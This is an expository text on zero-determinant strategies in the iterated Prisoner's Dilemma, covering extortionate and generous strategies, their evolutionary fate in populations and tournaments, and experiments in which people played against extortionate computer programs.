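Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that Alice can choose the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy so that a fixed formula ties her long-run payoff to Bob's, whatever Bob does. For example, she can make sure that she gains three times as much as he does, where a player's gain is their payoff above the 1 point per round they would get from mutual defection. Bob can raise both gains or lower both, but he can't change the ratio.

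William Press, a computational scientist, found the first of these strategies by accident, as he recounted in an exchange on the website Edge. He was searching by computer for stable memory-one strategies, and his program kept crashing. The crashes occurred on a plane in the space of strategies. The program relied on a player's strategy affecting that player's own score, which it doesn't do on this plane. Press showed the problem to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later.

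### The averaging argument

Press and Dyson wrote the players' long-run payoffs as determinants, numbers computed from a square grid of numbers. One column of the grid depends only on Alice's strategy, and she can choose it to make the determinant zero, which gives "zero-determinant" strategies their name. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund later found a proof that needs only averages, and Akin builds the theory on that proof in *The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

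Suppose Alice cooperates in 60 of the first 100 rounds. In rounds 2 to 101 she must then cooperate 59, 60 or 61 times, because the second count drops round 1 and adds round 101. Over n rounds, the two cooperation rates differ by at most 1/n. This difference approaches zero as the game gets longer, so the changes in her cooperation from one round to the next average out to zero.

Alice's strategy fixes the expected change after each outcome. Call her four probabilities of cooperating p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, for CC, CD, DC and DD in that order. After CC she has just cooperated and will do so again with probability p₁, so the expected change is p₁ − 1. After CD it is p₂ − 1. After DC or DD she has just defected, so the change is p₃ or p₄. If v(CC) is the long-run share of rounds with the outcome CC, and so on, then

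(p₁ − 1)·v(CC) + (p₂ − 1)·v(CD) + p₃·v(DC) + p₄·v(DD) = 0.

Bob's moves help determine the four shares, but his strategy doesn't appear in the equation. The equation holds even if he remembers the whole game, flips coins or changes his approach every hour. Alice picks the equation, and Bob can only choose among the combinations of shares that satisfy it.

### Taking three times the partner's gain

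Let Alice cooperate with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. This table compares the change in her cooperation with what each player gains over mutual defection:

| Outcome | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Alice's gain − 3 × Bob's gain | Expected change in Alice's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 − 1 = −4/26 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 − 1 = −13/26 |
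| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the one before it divided by 26. The averaging argument proves that the last column averages to zero over a long game, so the column before it must average to zero as well. In other words,

(Alice's payoff − 1) = 3 × (Bob's payoff − 1).

Press and Dyson call strategies of this kind extortionate. The multiple, here 3, is the extortion factor, written with the Greek letter χ (chi).

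Any divisor from 13 up, not only 26, gives four valid probabilities and the same relation between the payoffs. A divisor of 13 gives 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0, the version that Shulman (2012) works out for general χ in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. With a larger divisor, Alice changes her move less often, and the payoffs take longer to reach that relation.

Suppose Bob always cooperates. Only CC and DC can occur, and the equation becomes 4·v(CC) = 7·v(DC), so Alice cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. Bob averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91 points. Alice averages 21/11 + 20/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. Her gain over mutual defection is 30/11 and his is 10/11.

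Both players do better than under mutual defection, and together they earn 5.64 of the 6 points available each round, so the outcome is fairly efficient, though very unfair. Alice also earns more than the 3 points she would get from steady mutual cooperation, which contradicts premise 3.

### Why Bob should cooperate

Bob's defections still pay in the short run, but they also make Alice less likely to cooperate in the next round, and the cost turns out to be larger than the gain. Combining Alice's equation with the fact that the four shares add up to 1 gives

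Bob's payoff = 21/11 − (5/11)·v(CD) − (10/11)·v(DD).

Bob defects in both of the outcomes that remain in this formula, and both lower his average. He therefore earns the most by always cooperating, and no strategy of any length can raise his average above 21/11 points. If he cooperates at random half the time, he averages 1.52 points and Alice averages 2.56. If he then switches to full cooperation, his average rises by 0.39 and hers rises by three times as much.

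A player who cares only about his own score and treats Alice's strategy as fixed should therefore give her what she wants. Press and Dyson call such a player "evolutionary". The game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word in the Edge exchange because evolution happens to populations, whereas Press and Dyson's player is a single individual who adapts. The formula identifies Bob's best reply, but it doesn't prove that he will find it by trial and error.

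The two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because once Bob cooperates unconditionally, Alice could earn 5 points a round by always defecting. Bob's compliance makes sense only as long as she sticks to her probabilities. If he remembers just one round and has learned to cooperate after both CC and DC, he has no way to punish her if she abandons them. To protect himself, he would need to keep a longer record and notice that she was defecting in more than 4 rounds out of 11.

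### Defection, tit for tat and fixed scores

Extortion is easy to confuse with several other ways of playing. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, use the term "competitive" for a strategy whose player never earns less than the partner. In very long games, that covers always defect, tit for tat and extortion alike. They differ in what Bob can gain by cooperating:

| Alice's strategy | Relation she enforces | Bob's best reply | Alice's and Bob's payoffs |
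|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | (Alice − 1) = −4 × (Bob − 1) | Always defect | 1 and 1 |
| Tit for tat | Alice = Bob | Full cooperation | 3 and 3 |
| Extortion with χ = 3 | (Alice − 1) = 3 × (Bob − 1) | Full cooperation | 3.73 and 1.91 |
| Fixing Bob's payoff at 2 | Bob = 2 | Anything | 0.75 to 3.67, and 2 |

Always defecting also produces a straight-line relation between the players' scores, but the line slopes downward. Each time Bob cooperates, Alice gains 4 points and he loses 1, so he does better to stop. An extortioner lets Bob keep part of what his cooperation produces, so against a partner who acts in his own interest, the extortioner can end up with 3.73 points, while a steady defector ends up with 1.

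Tit for tat is the case χ = 1. For payoffs to be equal, Alice's payoff minus Bob's must average to zero. This difference is 0, −5, 5 and 0 for the four outcomes. Dividing by 5 gives 0, −1, 1 and 0, which are the changes in a tit-for-tat player's probability of cooperating. Dividing by 10 instead halves these changes and gives another strategy that equalises payoffs, with cooperation probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The equal payoffs can be low, since two tit-for-tat players who start by defecting each get 1 point a round forever.

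When χ is above 1, Alice must sometimes defect after mutual cooperation, since a pair that always cooperates gets equal payoffs. So no such extortioner is "nice" in Axelrod's sense. She also never cooperates after mutual defection. The pair can leave that state only if Bob cooperates first and scores 0 that round, and she then cooperates only about a quarter of the time.

Alice can also fix Bob's payoff. If she cooperates with probability 2/3 after CC, 0 after CD, 2/3 after DC and 1/3 after DD, he averages 2 points a round whatever he does. With other probabilities she can hold him to any average from 1 to 3. Akin notes that Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described these "equalizer" strategies in 1997. These strategies crashed Press's program because Bob's choices have no effect on his own score. Alice averages 3.67 points if he always cooperates and 0.75 if he always defects, but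 he has no reason to prefer one to the other. Extortion gives her less direct control over his score but gives him a reason to cooperate.

Alice can't fix her own payoff, as Shulman points out. She also can't force her own gain to be some fraction of Bob's, such as half. If Bob always cooperates, Alice gets at least 3 points a round and he gets at most 3, so she can't end up behind him.

### How long the game must be

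Everything above assumes a game so long that the opening rounds don't matter. When the continuation probability δ is below 1, Alice's first move counts, and there are fewer later rounds to correct the balance.

An extortioner therefore has to defect in the first round. If she cooperated first and Bob defected in every round, he would gain 4 points and she would lose 1, and she could not make up the loss in any later round.

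The averaging argument carries over with one change. Payoffs are now averages in which each round counts δ times as much as the one before. Alice's average cooperation is equal to δ times the average of the probabilities her strategy prescribes, because her opening defection contributes nothing. So δp₁, δp₂, δp₃ and δp₄ take the place of the original probabilities. If k is the divisor that was 26 before, she needs

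δp₁ = 1 − 4/k, δp₂ = 1 − 13/k, δp₃ = 7/k and δp₄ = 0.

At δ = 0.9, Alice can keep k = 26 and divide the old probabilities by 0.9, which gives about 0.94, 0.56, 0.30 and 0. If Bob always cooperates, he still averages 21/11 points per round against her. Over an expected ten rounds, he gets about 19 points and Alice gets about 37, while steady mutual cooperation would give them 30 each.

In shorter games, two constraints on k begin to matter. It must be at least 13, because p₂ can't be negative, and at most 4/(1 − δ), because p₁ can't exceed 1. Some k satisfies both only if δ is at least 9/13, or about 0.69. This corresponds to an expected 3.25 rounds, slightly more than tit for tat needs to be an equilibrium with itself.

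Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, derive the minimum for every extortion factor and prove that no strategy of any kind can do better. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 their formula comes to (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1). The payoffs in this table are for a partner who always cooperates:

| Extortion factor χ | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Joint payoff | Minimum δ | Expected rounds |
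|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 | 0.69 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| Without limit | Towards 4.33 | Towards 1 | Towards 5.33 | Towards 0.5 | Towards 2 |

A greedier split takes less time to enforce because Alice can correct the balance faster when she is ahead. She does this by cooperating. Each round in which both cooperate shifts the balance between her gain and χ times Bob's by 2(χ − 1) points in his favour. That is 4 points when χ = 3 but only 0.2 when χ = 1.1, so at χ = 1.1 a single exploited round takes a great many cooperative ones to correct.

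But as χ grows, Bob has less reason to cooperate. At χ = 10, cooperating earns him only 0.31 points a round more than always defecting would, while Alice gains 3.13. A shorter game mathematically suits high extortion factors, but it also gives Bob less time to learn that cooperating earns him more.

### Which relations a player can enforce

Dimou and McAvoy also give a general test for whether Alice can enforce a given relation. Each round moves a running balance for that relation up or down, as in the fourth column of the χ = 3 table. In a long enough game, she can enforce the relation exactly when she has one way of playing a round that never lowers the balance and another that never raises it, whatever Bob does. Either may involve randomising.

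With χ = 3, the balance changes by 7 or 0 when Alice defects and by −4 or −13 when she cooperates, so she can respond to any drift. The same test works in games with more than two moves, and a computer can quickly run it and find the shortest game that suffices.

They also prove that a longer memory would not let Alice enforce any more relations. If any strategy can enforce a relation at a given δ, so can one that uses only Bob's last move and the probability with which Alice cooperated in the previous round. All she needs to know about the past is how much she still has to correct the payoffs, and she can keep track of that with this one probability. For the extortionate relations in the table, an ordinary memory-one strategy is enough.

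This result is only about enforcement, so a longer memory could still help Alice recognise what sort of partner she has or decide when extortion isn't worth continuing.

Exact equality is the exception in the table because no finite game is long enough to enforce it. Suppose Alice plays tit for tat and Bob always defects. Bob takes a 5-point lead in the first round. After that they both defect and get equal payoffs, so Alice never catches up. If she instead defects first and then copies Bob, he can cooperate in every round, and she stays 5 points ahead. A 5-point lead averages out to zero in an endless game, but at δ = 0.9 it averages half a point a round.

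Dimou and McAvoy prove that in a game that treats both players alike, no strategy can guarantee exactly equal payoffs unless the horizon is infinite. So in short symmetric games Alice can guarantee an exact 3-to-1 division of the gains but not an exactly even one. Tit for tat comes close, though, keeping the players' total payoffs within 5 points of each other however long the game lasts. When the game's payoffs differ between the players, equality is sometimes enforceable even in a finite game.

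### Control over the running total

The usual statement that Alice "enforces a linear relation" is about long-run average payoffs, which don't always exist. Suppose Bob plays against a tit-for-tat player and alternates between blocks of cooperation and defection, each block three times as long as the one before. The share of rounds in which he has cooperated keeps swinging between about one quarter and three quarters, so neither player's average payoff converges.

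Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, shows that Alice keeps control even then. The proof takes the averaging argument and leaves out the division by the number of rounds. In the χ = 3 example, add up Alice's gain minus three times Bob's gain over any number of rounds. The expected total is always

26 × (her chance of cooperating in the next round − her chance of cooperating in the first).

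Both chances lie between 0 and 1, so the total stays within 26 points of zero however long the game lasts. After 1,000 rounds, the expected averages are within 0.026 points of the 3-to-1 relation. If Alice opens with a defection, the total can't fall below zero, so any discrepancy is in her favour.

This guarantee is stronger than the original one, which lets the total grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A divisor of 13 halves the bound, so the version of the strategy in which Alice reacts more sharply also constrains Bob more tightly. For tit for tat, the bound is 5 points. These bounds apply to expected totals, and luck can push the actual totals in a single game further apart.

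### Where extortion fails

So far, Alice has been extorting and Bob adjusting. If Bob also extorts with a factor of 3, Alice's gain must be three times his, and his must be three times hers. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so each earns 1 point a round. Akin proves the same for any two extortionate strategies with factors above 1.

Two extortioners are therefore not in equilibrium at these payoffs. If Alice extorts with χ = 3, Bob gets 1 point by extorting her back and 1.91 by cooperating. Almost any other change would also help him because, by the formula for his payoff, he earns more than 1 unless practically every round ends in mutual defection. He can prevent that by sometimes cooperating after both have defected. This suggests that extortioners will do badly if they mostly meet one another.

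Extortion also does poorly against partners who don't adjust. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, he enforces equal scores while Alice enforces her factor of 3, and both conditions can hold only if each player gets 1 point. If both start by cooperating, Alice's unprovoked defections lead to permanent mutual defection after about nine rounds on average. In a tournament of about twenty strategies run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, an extortioner with χ = 2 outscored its opponent in more matches than any entry except always defect, but only always defect finished with fewer total points.

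Shulman uses that result to argue against the more excited commentators on Press and Dyson's paper, who announced that unfairness had triumphed over tit for tat. Tit for tat succeeded on total points across many partners, whereas extortion succeeds in a narrower setting, with a single partner who can't leave and who keeps adjusting to get a higher score. Premise 3 is false in that setting.

Even there, Bob can refuse to cooperate until Alice offers better terms, although the best-reply calculation rules this out. If he defects every round instead of giving in, he gets 0.91 fewer points a round and she gets 2.73 fewer. Press and Dyson liken this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing.

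## Generosity: why large populations favour it over extortion

Extortion works on a single partner who can't leave and keeps adjusting. In a population where successful strategies spread, an extortioner meets many partners, and more of them become extortioners as extortion succeeds. Premise 3, that nobody gains by demanding more than an even share, is much more plausible in such a population.

### The mirror image of extortion

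An extortioner takes a fixed multiple of her partner's gain over mutual defection. A generous player bears a fixed multiple of her partner's loss relative to mutual cooperation. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this means

(3 − Alice's payoff) = χ × (3 − Bob's payoff), with χ above 1.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin defined these strategies in 2012, in a commentary on Press and Dyson's paper. For example, let χ = 1.5, and let Alice cooperate with probability 1 after CC, 1/4 after CD, 13/16 after DC and 1/8 after DD:

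| Outcome | Alice's loss | Bob's loss | 1.5 × Bob's loss − Alice's loss | Expected change in Alice's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 3 | −2 | −6 | 1/4 − 1 = −6/8 |
| DC | −2 | 3 | 6.5 | 13/16 = 6.5/8 |
| DD | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/8 |

The last column averages to zero over a long game, so the column before it does too, and Alice's loss is 1.5 times Bob's.

If Bob always cooperates, he and Alice get 3 points each. If he always defects, he averages 1.57 and she averages 0.86, so he beats her but gets 1.43 points a round less than he would by cooperating. No strategy can get him more than 3, because the formula would then give Alice more than 3 as well, and the pair has only 6 points to share. A generous strategy is therefore an equilibrium with itself.

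An extortionate strategy and a generous one can differ only in their first move. In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe and colleagues give an example with a continuation probability of δ = 0.8, where a player cooperates with probability 1, 1/8, 3/4 and 0 after the four outcomes. If she defects in the first round, her strategy is extortionate with χ = 2, and against a partner who always cooperates she gets 3.5 points a round while the partner gets 2.25. If she cooperates in the first round, her strategy is generous with χ = 2, and they get 3 each.

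### Partner strategies and "good" strategies

Generous strategies belong to a larger family that Hilbe and colleagues call partner strategies. A nice strategy is a partner strategy if, whenever its player averages less than 3, the other player does too. If Bob cooperates fully with such a player, both average 3, but if he tries to get more than 3, he averages less.

For a nice memory-one strategy at these payoffs, their test comes down to two inequalities, where p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the probabilities of cooperating after CD, DC and DD:

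- δ(2 − p₂ − p₄) > 1, which keeps a steady defector below 3 points.
- δ(5 − 3p₂ − 2p₃) > 2, which does the same to a partner who defects at the start and after every round of mutual cooperation, and otherwise cooperates.

Tit for tat passes above 2/3 and grim trigger above 1/2, the same thresholds above which they are equilibria. Win-stay lose-shift never passes at these payoffs because it does poorly against steady defectors.

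The "good" strategies in Akin's work are partner strategies for endless games. Generous strategies are the zero-determinant strategies that are also partner strategies. A player using a generous strategy never earns more than the other player, which isn't true of every partner strategy.

### Winning every match and losing the population

Suppose a large population contains generous players with χ = 1.5 and extortioners with χ = 3. When the two kinds meet, both formulas have to hold, and only one pair of payoffs satisfies them:

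| | Against a generous player | Against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous player earns** | 3 | 1.29 |
| **Extortioner earns** | 1.86 | 1 |

When an extortioner plays a generous player, the extortioner scores 1.86 and the generous player 1.29. But against either type of opponent, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would. Generous players therefore have the higher average whatever the mix of the population, and they spread until the extortioners are gone.

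Large populations favour generosity because generous players do better against each other than extortioners do. Two extortioners get only 1 point each, whereas two generous players reach full cooperation. Each generous player's loss must be 1.5 times the other's, which is possible only if both losses are zero. Generous players can therefore do well without outscoring anyone, while an extortioner's wins don't make up for her low scores against other extortioners.

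Unconditional cooperators are easier to exploit. A population of extortioners and unconditional cooperators settles at five cooperators for every four extortioners, where both average about 2.5 points. But a defector who enters this mixture averages 3.2 points, so extortion doesn't last there either.

Extortioners could escape the problem if they recognised one another. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) mentions "tag-based" strategies, whose players extort only those without their tag. If tagged extortioners cooperate with each other, they earn 3 points from those games instead of 1. In the example above, they then outscore generous players once they make up more than 40% of the population.

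That advantage is easily lost. If the generous players learn to read the tag and defect against anyone who carries it, each side gets 1 point in every mixed match, and the extortioners need a majority to come out ahead. A defector who copies the tag does even better, getting 5 points a round against each extortioner who mistakes it for another extortioner.

### Which strategies resist replacement

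The example has only two strategies, but Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, asked which strategies can hold a population of N players against any mutant. They call a strategy robust if no single mutant has a better chance of taking over than a neutral one, whose chance is 1 in N.

They found that in a population of N players, a generous strategy is robust when its factor χ is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). This limit is 1.5 for 5 players and 1.97 for 100, and it approaches 2 as populations grow. The limit applies when selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom.

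The limit of 2 follows from how often mutants and residents meet. Under weak selection in a large population, a mutant has a better-than-neutral chance of taking over if mutants would outscore residents when they make up one third of the population. The most dangerous mutants cooperate fully with each other, so they fall short of 3 points only against residents, in two thirds of their matches. Residents fall short only against mutants, in one third of theirs. A resident can therefore fall short by up to twice as much per mixed match as a mutant does and still match its average score. Mutants outscore residents that are more generous than that.

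Only generous zero-determinant strategies can be robust against every mutant. In any population of more than two players, a robust generous strategy has a better chance of replacing an extortionate one than a neutral mutant would.

Stewart and Plotkin checked this with simulations of the donation game, in which a cooperator loses 1 and the other player gains 3. They started 1,000 populations of 100 players with randomly chosen extortionate strategies and allowed only zero-determinant mutants. On average, the populations moved from extortion to generosity and stayed there.

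In another simulation, mutants could have any memory-one strategy. Except when very small, populations spent less time near extortionate strategies than chance would predict, but more than 100 times as long as chance would predict near robust generous ones. These generous strategies make up a tiny part of the space of possible strategies, so even 100 times the chance level can be a modest share of the time. Populations can also drift away from robust strategies through neutral mutations.

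Strategies can also cooperate successfully without being generous. Win-stay lose-shift is "good" in this donation game but not generous, and populations spent a lot of time near it too. Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that can selectively replace win-stay lose-shift. In direct competition, the winner depended on population size, mutation rate and which other strategies were present.

### Extortion as a step toward cooperation

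Extortioners don't last, but they can help end a period of defection. Hilbe and colleagues show this with the same donation game and extortioners with χ = 2. When the only strategies were always defect and win-stay lose-shift, the population mostly defected, whatever its size. When they added extortioners, win-stay lose-shift took over in large enough populations. Adding tit for tat had the same effect.

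Like suspicious tit for tat, extortioners can drift into a population of defectors and then reward newcomers who cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone generous player with χ = 1.5 earns 0.86 from each defector and 1.29 from each extortioner. Everyone else earns 1, so the generous player does better once extortioners make up more than a third of the population, and generous players then spread by selection.

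In simulations with all memory-one strategies and 10 million mutants, Hilbe and colleagues again found that larger populations earned more on average. These populations tended toward strategies like win-stay lose-shift, and extortion was common only in small populations.

Cooperation reached this way isn't permanent. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) followed populations that change in small steps. Extortioners helped large populations move from selfish strategies to "compliant" ones, whose players never earn more than their partners. Other strategies could then undermine the compliant ones, and the cycle started again.

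How players update their strategies also matters. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) studied five strategies on networks where players meet only their neighbours. When players imitated a neighbour, neither extortion nor unconditional cooperation survived. When players instead used "myopic" updating, switching to whichever strategy would give a higher payoff against their current neighbours, all five could coexist if the temptation to defect was large enough or some players had many more neighbours than others.

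### Very small populations

In a population of two, an extortioner never has to play another extortioner, and beating its only opponent makes it the most successful player. As the population grows, winning individual matches matters less.

Suppose a newcomer joins a group of extortioners, making M players in all, and scores g more points a round against each of them than mutual defection would give. Each extortioner gains χg over mutual defection against the newcomer and nothing against the other extortioners, so her average gain is χg/(M − 1). The newcomer's average gain is g, which is higher if M is greater than 1 + χ. With χ = 3, the group must have at least five players.

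Hilbe and colleagues give the same condition for win-stay lose-shift to outscore extortion at every mix of the two. In their simulations with all memory-one strategies, extortion lost its advantage above about 10 players. The exception is therefore largely limited to small groups of players who copy whoever is ahead.

Longer memories may remove even this exception. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search for strategies that sustain full cooperation with a willing partner and never earn less than any partner. A few strategies that remember three rounds do both, and they are robust at every population size. However, they work only if the game never ends. In a game that may end, a player who must never fall behind can't be the first to cooperate, but a partner strategy has to open with cooperation.

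### The Red King effect

A more important exception arises when the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live inside them. Hilbe and colleagues also mention buyers and sellers, and rulers and subjects. An extortionate host plays only against microbes, so it never loses payoff by meeting another extortioner.

Separation alone isn't enough, though. Once the microbes cooperate unconditionally, a host earns more by always defecting, and the microbes then stop cooperating. For extortion to last, hosts have to change more slowly than microbes:

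1. Microbes reproduce many times during one host generation, so those inside each host evolve toward the best reply to that host's strategy.
2. They defect against a host who always cooperates, and against one who always defects. They cooperate with a host who plays tit for tat or extorts.
3. Selection among hosts therefore compares their payoffs after the microbes have adapted. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a host who always cooperates ends up with 0 points a round, one who always defects with 1, one who plays tit for tat with 3, and one who extorts with χ = 3 with 3.73.
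4. The extortionate hosts leave the most offspring. A host that switches to steady defection gets 5 points a round at first, but its microbes soon stop cooperating and its payoff drops to 1.

Evolutionary biologists call the advantage of evolving more slowly the Red King effect, a play on the better-known Red Queen effect, in which species have to keep evolving just to hold their position. In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe and colleagues compare slow evolution to a commitment device, because the slow side can't abandon its demand in time for the fast side to benefit from holding out.

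Their simulation had 80 hosts with 25 microbes each, playing the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Everyone cooperated at the start. When both sides evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the microbes evolved 500 times faster, they did better at first by defecting, but the hosts then evolved extortionate strategies and eventually took more than 90% of the surplus, which corresponds to an extortion factor of at least 9.

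These were single runs that Hilbe and colleagues describe as typical, and they compare only two speed ratios, so they don't show how much the speeds must differ for extortion to succeed. But the reasoning doesn't depend on biology. Premise 3 can fail even in large populations if the two sides are separate and one adapts much faster than the other.

### When the payoffs evolve too

All these results come from games with fixed payoffs. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let the payoffs evolve along with the strategies. Populations of 100 began with the same donation game, in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3. Mutations could then raise or lower the cost and benefit together, with the benefit changing by 1.25 for every change of 1 in the cost.

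At first, cooperators dominated. Among them, a mutation that raises both the benefit and the cost of cooperation is advantageous, because mutual cooperation earns each player the benefit minus the cost. When the cost rises from 1 to 5 and the benefit from 3 to 8, mutual cooperation is worth 3 points instead of 2.

But the benefit has also fallen from 3 times the cost to 1.6 times, and this ratio determines how well cooperation resists defectors. Stewart and Plotkin's exact conditions for robustness under strong selection imply that at a ratio of 3, about 71% of the memory-one strategies that keep cooperating with their own kind are robust. As the ratio nears 1.25, that share falls to about 10%, while the robust share of strategies that keep defecting with their own kind rises from 13% to 37%.

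Cooperation collapsed in the simulations, and average payoffs often fell even as the potential reward for cooperating grew. When another kind of mutation let exploited cooperators recover part of the benefit they had lost, the game stopped being a prisoner's dilemma, and players began taking turns cooperating and defecting.

The result depends on the trade-off between the benefit and cost of cooperating. Cooperation survived when the benefit could rise without the cost rising too. It also grew more common when costs changed faster than benefits, although mutual cooperation then gave players a lower payoff. Population size may matter too. Stewart and Plotkin used 100 players and rare mutations, conditions that also limited cooperation in Nowak's simulations.

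### What predicts success in large tournaments

Tournaments test strategies against a much more varied field than these models do. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran one with 204 strategies at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Strategy | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection | Points per round | Rank |
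|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained strategy | 23% | 9% | 2.94 | 1 |
| Generous, χ = 2 | 0% | 8% | 2.72 | 31 |
| Tit for tat | 0% | 16% | 2.64 | 69 |
| Extortion, χ = 2 | 85% | 65% | 1.82 | 200 |
| Extortion, χ = 4 | 87% | 70% | 1.82 | 201 |
| Always defect | 93% | 80% | 1.81 | 203 |

The extortioners won most of their matches but finished near the bottom, which is consistent with the population models. The generous strategy finished far above them without winning a match.

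Knight and colleagues also measured how extortionate each strategy was. From the record of a match, they estimated a player's four probabilities of cooperating (p₁ to p₄) and calculated how far these were from the nearest extortionate strategy. At these payoffs, exact extortion requires p₄ = 0, p₂ + p₃ < 1 and p₁ = (2(p₂ + p₃) + 1)/3. The method recovered the extortion factors of known extortioners almost perfectly from long matches. Over 20 rounds, though, chance can make even a true extortioner hard to recognise, so a partner may need a long record to be sure.

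By this measure, the trained strategies from *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* came close to extortion against weak opponents but not against one another. These strategies again led the field. When Knight and colleagues let all the strategies compete in an evolving population, those whose behaviour varied with the opponent were most likely to survive. This complicates the case for generosity, because a player who can tell opponents apart may do best by being fair to the strong and exploiting the weak.

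The result of a single tournament depends on which strategies enter, as it did in Axelrod's. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) therefore reports results from about 45,600 tournaments, each with entrants drawn at random from 195 strategies. Some tournaments had accidental moves or uncertain endings, and no strategy did well in every format.

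In standard tournaments, strategies that kept cooperating after mutual cooperation tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.50. Those that readily cooperated after mutual defection tended to rank lower, with a correlation of 0.41. Winners typically cooperated about as often as the average entrant. After being exploited, they often cooperated about half the time, which is more forgiving than tit for tat.

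Strategies closer to the extortionate ones also ranked higher, and Glynatsi and colleagues take this as evidence that a little envy helps. This measure alone is not enough to show that envy helps, because tit for tat lies on the edge of the extortionate set, at χ = 1. A strategy can score as nearly extortionate just by reciprocating strictly.

Winning strategies were more forgiving in tournaments with accidental moves and less forgiving when matches were likely to be short. In tournaments with both conditions, cooperative strategies tended to rank lower, and niceness lost its advantage.

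## Refusal: what people do when a partner extorts them

Bob's best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate in every round, but he can also refuse, which means accepting a lower payoff so that an unfair partner earns less. With an extortion factor of 3, Alice loses three points for every point Bob gives up. The greedier the extortioner, the less Bob has to give up to reduce her payoff by a given amount.

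A person who defects against an extortioner may be refusing, or he may not have discovered that cooperating would earn him more. Both lead to the same moves, so experimenters have to change the game to tell them apart. More practice should help someone who hasn't found the best reply, but it may only convince a refuser that the partner is unfair. A refuser who hopes for better terms also has no reason to keep defecting against a partner who can't change.

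### Sixty rounds against an unidentified partner

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students didn't know that their partner was a program or how long the game would last. They knew only that they would face the same opponent for many rounds, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which later used the data to test models of learning.

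The payoffs were the usual ones, with each point worth 10 cents. The strongly extortionate program used the sharper version of the χ = 3 strategy, with a divisor of 13, and the mildly extortionate one used a factor of 1.5. The two generous programs applied the same two factors to losses relative to mutual cooperation.

| Program | χ | People | Program's payoff if the person always cooperates | Program's actual payoff | Person's actual payoff |
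|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 3 | 16 | 3.73 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Mildly extortionate | 1.5 | 14 | 3.31 | 2.08 | About 1.7 |
| Mildly generous | 1.5 | 14 | 3 | 2.35 | About 2.6 |
| Strongly generous | 3 | 16 | 3 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

Participants' payoffs against the strong programs are calculated from their average earnings, minus a €10 show-up fee. Their payoffs against the mild programs are calculated from the relation that each program enforces.

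Both extortioners outscored their partners, as the theory predicts, but both earned less than either generous program. Together, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners.

People cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortioners and 68% with the generous programs. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% to 76%. With the extortioners it rose from 30% to 40%, which could be chance. In those last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

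Extortion lost by a small margin. Against a partner who cooperates at random, the strongly extortionate program beats the best generous score of 2.37 once the partner cooperates in about 43% of rounds.

### Refusal, ignorance or habit

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the low cooperation as refusal. They estimate that when a person cooperated 10 percentage points less with the strong extortioner, the person lost 0.11 points a round and the program lost 0.29. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

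They doubt that ignorance explains the result, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, yet people learned to cooperate with them. The payoffs support this doubt, since switching from constant defection to constant cooperation gained a player 0.91 points a round against the strong extortioner and only 0.77 against the strongly generous program.

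However, the extortionate program's responses were harder to learn from than the generous program's. After a person cooperated, the strongly generous program always cooperated in the next round, while the strongly extortionate one did so only 54% or 69% of the time, depending on its own last move.

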